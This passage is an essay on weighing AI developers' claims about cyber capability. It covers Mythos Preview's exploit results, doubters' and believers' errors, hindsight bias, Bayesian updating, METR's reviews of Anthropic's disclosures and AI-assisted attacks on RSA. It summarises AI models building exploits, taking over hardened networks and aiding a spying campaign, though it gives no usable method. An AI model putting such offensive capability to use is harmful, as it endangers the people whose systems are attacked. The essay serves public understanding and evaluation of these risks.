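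The events of October make it hard to argue that the warnings came to nothing, though those events fell well short of the attacks on major infrastructure that Friedman imagined. The flaws that caused the most trouble came from a different company's model, and the consequences of Mythos Preview itself are still unclear.

### Why the doubters went wrong

*Mythical Threats* (Lusthaus, 2026) describes two camps that form whenever AI comes up. After the April announcement, finance ministers and central bankers spoke of a threat to the financial system, while sceptical experts called the news a "nothingburger". Lusthaus, who studies cybercrime, notes that the enthusiasts include AI companies and their advocates, and also independent people who are genuinely impressed.

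Doubters and believers each found it easiest to answer the other side's wildest claims. Richard Windsor, an analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Is Anthropic's Mythos a cybersecurity breakthrough, or just 'criti-hype'?*, said there was no chance of Mythos "commanding a robot army to wipe out humanity", but Anthropic's announcement was about flaws in software.

Windsor also reasoned from past false alarms. He said that people had called GPT-2 and OpenAI's later o1 model too dangerous to release, that OpenAI released both, and that the world didn't end. In his view, neither was the great leap towards superintelligence that would have justified the fear. But a model far short of superintelligence can still write a working browser exploit, and OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was about fake text rather than hacking. The closest precedents for a claim about hacking ability were the tests of 2024, several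 of which had made models look less capable than they were.

The history of fuzzers, which are automated bug-finding tools, may be a better guide. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers first became widely used, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers later became a standard way for developers to protect their code. Someone who remembers only the later period would count the original warning as a false alarm.

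Research on tornado warnings gives some idea of the harm false alarms do. About 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of how people in the south-eastern states respond to them. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter statistically modelled deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Because the share of false alarms varies across the country, they could test whether casualties were higher where false alarms were more common, with other factors held constant.

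Simmons and Sutter found that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more expected injuries. They also estimated that a fall in the national share of false alarms over the period had cut deaths by 4–11%. The likely explanation is that people who have sat through many false alarms are slower to take shelter, though the study measured casualties, not how people responded to warnings. Places with many false alarms could also differ in ways the model missed.

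Part of this carries over to AI. If developers often warn of disasters that don't arrive, security teams may be slower to act on a later warning that is correct. The study also found that false alarms and the length of warning had effects of about the same size, so the weather service couldn't save lives simply by issuing more warnings or fewer. Likewise, a developer that announces every suspected danger early may not make people safer.

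The numbers for tornado warnings don't apply to warnings about AI. The weather service issues many warnings, each for a particular place and a short period, so people soon know whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI come from competing companies, with no date and no agreed sign that the danger has passed. Even for tornadoes, researchers have found that people differ widely on what counts as a false alarm. People can disagree much more easily about GPT-2, whose developer was unsure of its own decision and then released the model in stages.

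The tornado study is also about how people respond to warnings. It gives no reason to think the next warning is false, since a false alarm last week doesn't make a tornado less likely today.

Doubters made a similar mistake about commercial motive. *Against credulous AI hype* suggested that Anthropic was promoting a model that wasn't ready, to build excitement before selling shares to the public. Windsor also guessed that the model was still in testing, and predicted that Anthropic would declare it safe just before it next needed to raise money. The motive was real, but it can only explain why a company publishes a result. The claim that the model wasn't ready looks weak now, because Epoch AI found that Anthropic's partners received the stronger version on the day of the announcement.

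Other doubters trusted tests that couldn't show the difference they were looking for. Newport suggested that Mythos could be little more than Opus 4.6 with some tuning for "a handful of benchmarks". The suggestion was useful because outsiders could check it. In May, Lee and Brumley published a benchmark that hadn't been available to tune for. Mythos Preview built complete exploits on it, while Opus 4.7, a newer model than the one Newport named, built none.

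Some of the evidence against Newport's theory was public on the first day. In Anthropic's crash test on open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275. That is a little over twice as many, which could be seen as steady progress. In the most severe grade, complete control of the program, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic ran the test itself, so doubters had a reason to wait for someone else's figures, but the test did show that the size of the improvement depended on how hard the task was.

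The doubters were right about a lot. It is still unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the 80–90% figure for the spying campaign, and most of the attacks people feared in April haven't happened. But many doubters wrongly concluded from the lack of proof that the model was ordinary.

### Why the believers went wrong

Believers often confused finding a flaw in a system with breaking into it. Friedman made this mistake when he inferred from flaws in every major system that any of them could be hacked, and Senator Warner's remark about classified systems invited the same confusion. Jack Gold, another analyst quoted by Fierce Network, warned in the week of the announcement that a vulnerability isn't necessarily easy to exploit.

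A successful attack takes more than an exploit. Lambert describes an experiment in which Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the right version of Firefox. This is a serious result for a model that people can download and run themselves. But a criminal would still have to put the page online and get people with that version of Firefox to visit it.

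Believers also treated the best result as typical. News reports led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardest network, and the Illinois agent's 87% included any flaw it exploited in at least one of five tries. Mythos Preview's ten complete takeovers in the crash test came from about 7,000 runs, or one in 700. The best result matters when an attacker can keep trying and nobody is watching, but it is a poor guide to what will usually happen to an average company.

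A third mistake was to treat headlines as if they were the reports. CyberScoop's article on the spying campaign, for example, described about 30 targets as at least 30 breaches. The *New York Times* headline about a "Terrifying Warning Sign" reached many people who never read Anthropic's technical post, which listed attacks the model couldn't finish. When Lambert looked for the predictions he remembered as exaggerated, one of his examples was Anthropic's own sentence, which says only that the effects "could be severe". Some critics had told him that nobody serious had promised a disaster. He answered that what matters is how people hear a message, whatever its exact words. That is a good reason to write carefully, but it also means people can blame a developer for a forecast it never made.

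Critics can spread a seller's claims too. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for this. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their makers promise, defines it as criticism that depends on the hype around a technology and adds to it. The paper's example is software sold as able to read people's emotions. A campaign that treats the software as dangerously powerful in one setting can reinforce the makers' claim that it works, and so help them sell it in other settings, such as hiring. The paper also contrasts "wishful worries" about an imaginary version of a technology with the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

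Fierce Network used the word more loosely, for any warning that brings in money, including a company's warning about its own product. A false warning of that kind is just marketing. Vinsel's idea fits commentators better. Friedman wasn't selling Mythos Preview, and he presented his column as a warning, but he described the model as more powerful than its maker had.

Criti-hype is a concept, not an experimental finding, so there is no measured effect to apply to these cases. It also best fits products that don't do what their makers say. Mythos Preview could build exploits, so people who repeated that were stating a fact, even though it helped Anthropic. The term does fit the claims that people added to this, such as Wiblin's line about breaking into almost any computer on Earth, which he later regretted. The paper's point about wishful worries also partly applies. A company that spent April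 worrying about an unstoppable model might have done better to install the fixes it already had, though those fixes would also help protect it from the model.

Both sides relied on sources with something to sell. The leading doubters relied on AISLE, which was promoting its own bug-finding system, and believers relied on Anthropic and the partners it had chosen. Neither group could easily have avoided this in April, because the people who know most about AI and security usually work for companies in the business. The mistake was to be skeptical of only one side's sources because of their commercial interests.

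### Remembering the prediction

People also tend to forget how surprised they were. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this with students in Israel shortly before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, when the trip was over, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to work out what they would have said if they couldn't remember. The students then marked which of the events they believed had happened.

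When students believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of them generally remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. The share was 67% two weeks after the prediction and 84% after three to six months, though a difference of that size could just about be chance. According to the line the researchers fitted to the answers, a student who had given an event a 20% chance and believed it had happened would typically remember having said about 61%. The exact figure is uncertain because some points on that line rest on five answers or fewer.

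The bias was much less consistent for events that the students believed hadn't happened. Only 57% generally remembered giving a lower probability than they had, and in one class about 60% generally remembered giving a higher one.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network in all twelve runs, and the study suggests that many people will come to feel they had expected it. But the catastrophe that some people predicted for the spring didn't happen, and the study gives little reason to expect a consistent bias in how people remember their expectations about such events. It can't support the idea that everyone who feared an attack in April now remembers being calm.

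The students also differed from commentators in ways that call for caution. They wrote down their numbers privately and had no reputation to protect. Commentators publish their views, so others can look them up, but commentators also have more reason to remember their views as more accurate than they were. Most never gave a number, so someone who wrote in April that the danger was "overblown" or "severe" can make almost any outcome fit the word without misremembering anything.

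The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected the best model of 2025 to score 62% on Cybench, but the result was 82%. Without a written record of their forecasts, many respondents might now believe they had expected about 80%.

Researchers have found that hindsight also leads people to exaggerate what others must have known in advance, and so to judge them too harshly. For instance, someone who called GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview equals in early May agreed with most of the public scores. Newport's theory about tuned benchmarks was wrong, but the test that gives the strongest evidence against it came out a month after the announcement.

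Fischhoff and Beyth thought this kind of forgetting could make people worse at predicting. For example, someone might give an event a 30% chance, see it happen, and later remember having said 50%. If they then decide to prepare for anything with a 50% chance, they will still be unprepared for the next event they give 30%. The essay *Hindsight bias* quotes a later warning from Fischhoff that people who underestimate past surprises put their own beliefs through "inordinately weak tests", and it advises writing predictions down in advance. Lambert had done that, so he could quote himself in October and see that he had never defined "fine".

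## How much weight to give the next announcement

In April 2026, Newport proposed discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had verified them. The opposite policy is to accept a claim provisionally, because waiting for proof uses up time that defenders need. A slower approach is to separately weigh the claims about what a model can do, how much it improves on earlier models, and what the consequences will be.

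### Three policies

Newport saw the Mythos launch as part of a pattern. He quoted the commentator Mo Bitar, who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple selling a slightly better iPhone every year. The policy would have protected people from the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks if they had also applied it to universities and security firms.

Discounting announcements works badly when nobody can verify the claim. A year after Anthropic's report on the spying campaign, a strict follower of the policy would still be ignoring all of it, including the intrusions, which probably happened. The policy is also easy to misread as a reason to feel calm. Someone who discounts an announcement should go on believing whatever they believed the day before, and by April 2026 there was already good evidence that AI could find and exploit flaws, some of it described in Newport's own article.

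The best argument for acting early is Wiblin's point that defenders need a major response however big the latest jump was. The record gives this some support, since none of the developers' claims about ability in the eight cases was overstated in its main point. But people who accept a whole announcement tend to accept its predictions too, and those have a much weaker record. A security team that treats each new model as an emergency will also have less time for ordinary work.

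Weighing the parts separately avoids both problems. Wiblin did roughly this when he looked back at Mythos, but few readers have time to go through a dozen arguments for every launch. A rough version takes a few minutes, and a little arithmetic helps.

### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

You can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a piece of evidence should change your mind. You start with how likely you thought the claim was, then adjust that for how much more often you would see this evidence if the claim were true than if it were false.

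The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a company's next model can take over a well-defended network. If it can, there is a 90% chance that the company will announce this. If it can't, there is still a 30% chance that the company will announce that it can, because its staff have made a mistake or want publicity. An outside tester then tries the model. A model with the ability has an 80% chance of passing the test, and a model without it has a 10% chance.

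It is easiest to imagine 1,000 companies in this position:

| | Model has the ability | Model lacks it | Share with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Company announces the ability | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| Model also passes the outside test | 216 | 21 | 91% |

Given the announcement, the probability that the claim is true is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48, or about 56%. The announcement is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while a pass on the test is eight times as likely, so a pass is much stronger evidence.

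An announcement is weaker evidence when companies have a strong incentive to make one. If companies without the ability would announce it with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3, there would be 560 false announcements for every 270 true ones, and the announcement would raise your estimate only from 30% to 33%. A pass on the outside test would still raise it to 79%. Following Newport's policy means assuming that companies would make the announcement almost as often if it were false, while accepting claims provisionally means assuming that false announcements are rare. Either assumption can be right for a particular company and claim. An announcement is stronger evidence if the company has done something that would make a false claim hurt it more, such as publishing hashes of its bug reports.

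A failed test after the announcement should also change the estimate, lowering it from 56% to 22% in the original example. But if the testers' elicitation was so weak that a capable model would pass only half the time, a failure should lower it only to 42%. Weak elicitation is why many people made too much of low scores in 2024.

Each piece of evidence should also count only once. A second independent pass would raise the estimate from 91% to about 99%, but a second article about the first pass should leave it unchanged.

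### Believing a claim and preparing for it

You can doubt a claim and still prepare for it. A precaution is worth paying for if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would cost a firm $100,000, that it will happen if the claim is true and not otherwise, and that any one of these precautions would stop it:

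| Precaution | Cost | Worth it if the chance is above | When the estimate gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes faster | $5,000 | 5% | Before the announcement (30%) |
| Extra monitoring | $50,000 | 50% | After the announcement (56%) |
| Replacing an old system | $80,000 | 80% | After the outside test (91%) |

The firm should start installing fixes faster even if it ignores the announcement. It should wait for the test before replacing the old system.

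The monitoring is a harder decision. Buying it straight after the announcement saves the firm an average of about $6,000. If the firm can safely wait for the test and buy only if the model passes, it saves an average of about $20,000, because it usually avoids paying for protection against a false claim. But with these numbers, the firm should buy at once if there is more than about a 31% chance that an attack would arrive before the test result. Delay is therefore costly for some precautions and not for others, depending on the price and on how soon attackers are likely to get the ability.

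Real precautions are rarely this neat. Faster fixes don't stop every attack, for example, though they also help against ordinary ones.

### What makes a report more informative

Some details make it much easier to judge how likely a developer would be to report the same result if its claim were false:

- How many runs there were, including failures. The Illinois agent's 87% looked much better than its success rate per try.
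- How often the model reports flaws that aren't there. If the outside test in the example passed incapable models with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, a pass would raise the estimate to 72% instead of 91%.
- How earlier models did on the same tasks with the same budget. Without this, a reader can't tell a better model from a bigger bill.
- Which checkpoint the testers used. In June, METR (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5 generally did better than "an early checkpoint" of Mythos Preview on 38 hard software tasks, so readers knew the comparison wasn't with the stronger version. METR also admitted that the tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities.
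- Whether the testers were free to publish what they found. A favourable review means less if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

Outside testers often work under conditions that limit this freedom. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto it or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it isn't evidence about reviews that a company might have vetoed.

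If a developer must keep some evidence secret, the testers can at least tell readers whether it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the top that, except where noted otherwise, no company withheld further information that was important to METR's conclusions.

A good review also judges a conclusion separately from the evidence given for it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate and relied on other evidence instead. Anthropic had surveyed too few of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

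### A claim that was too low

Companies don't always exaggerate. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The claim was about research speed, not hacking, but it is a useful case because METR later saw the private version.

Anthropic was less sure in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording would have fit a speed-up of 1.3 equally well.

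The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup in progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

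No public evidence shows that Anthropic chose its words to stay below the safety threshold. Still, a company has less reason to exaggerate when a higher number would put it over such a threshold, so readers should ask whether the company had more reason to overstate or understate a claim before they discount it.

METR published its own estimate on the same day. It judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. The October estimate also includes progress made after the August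 report, so it can't by itself show that the August figure was wrong.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

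In terms of the earlier example, METR's judgement is a test whose error rates outsiders can't work out. It is reassuring that METR took no payment, spent eleven weeks on the work and told readers where a redaction mattered. It also seems to have changed its mind, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. But the team wasn't unanimous, and it worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. One member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic during or before the project, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, which suggests its criticism was sincere but perhaps milder than it would otherwise have been.

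A reader could reasonably conclude that the speed-up was probably closer to 2x than 1x, but with less confidence than METR has.

### Trying the method on RSA

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made attacks on 1024-bit RSA cheaper. RSA is a widely used way to encrypt and sign data. Its security depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number into the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that one method makes it cheaper to forge signatures and the other to factor keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure against both.

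The claim about ability starts out likely to be true, because AI had already helped with similar work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It affected no working product. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, adds that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from a US standards process.

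Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that in September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to adapt existing factoring software, then factored an 896-bit RSA number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. Anyone can check such a result by multiplying the two factors.

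Cryptographers can also check DeepMind's mathematics without access to its models, so they would probably find a false claim quickly. It is harder to know how much of the work the agents did and how much the cryptographers working with them did. As with the spying campaign, the best evidence is in the company's records.

The improvement looks modest. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the reduction in computation at 3.5 times. By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit one. The saving is therefore useful for attacking a 1024-bit key but almost irrelevant for a 2048-bit key.

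This result alone is unlikely to have large-scale consequences. A single forgery takes four billion requests, according to Antipov's headline. At a thousand requests a second, that would take about 46 days, and the system's owner might well notice. Organisations that still use 1024-bit keys should replace them anyway, because the keys were already weak and the announcement only makes the job more urgent.

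DeepMind's result gives almost no support to the separate rumours, later in November, that an AI lab had broken 2048-bit RSA. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Germany's information security agency was examining the claim. By 5 December, no lab had announced such a break and nobody had shown one publicly, according to *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (Stone, 2026). US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies did not name the algorithm and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The rumour is unconfirmed, but an organisation that would need years to change its encryption has good reason to begin planning.

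### Keeping score

You can test your estimates by writing them down and scoring them. A useful record includes the date, a probability, a deadline, a description of the event, and the source you will use to decide whether it happened. The description should be precise enough for someone else to judge the outcome, so "AI will make RSA unsafe" is too vague.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far your probabilities were from what happened. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract that from your probability, and square the result. Then average over all your forecasts. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible score. Here are three invented forecasts about the RSA announcement, with invented outcomes:

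| Event by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cryptographers publish a confirmation of both methods | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Someone publishes the factors of a 1024-bit RSA challenge number | 40% | No | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |
| A security firm reports a real attack using either method | 5% | No | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

The average is about 0.06. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. If the attack had happened, the third forecast would have scored about 0.90 and the average would have been 0.36, so the score heavily penalises confident mistakes.

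It also rewards honesty with a lower, better score. If you think an event has a 70% chance, your expected score is 0.21 if you say 70%, 0.25 if you hedge and say 50%, and 0.30 if you exaggerate and say 100%.

A few forecasts are weak evidence of skill, and easy questions make anyone look good. Someone who gives every catastrophe a 1% chance will score almost perfectly until one happens. Comparing your score with other people's on the same questions is a better test. It also helps to keep separate averages for ability, jump and consequences, because you may be good at judging one and poor at another.

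Some claims will still be open at the deadline because the developer holds the evidence. These claims stay on the list but don't count toward the average. If most of one company's claims are still open for this reason, its next announcement deserves less weight.
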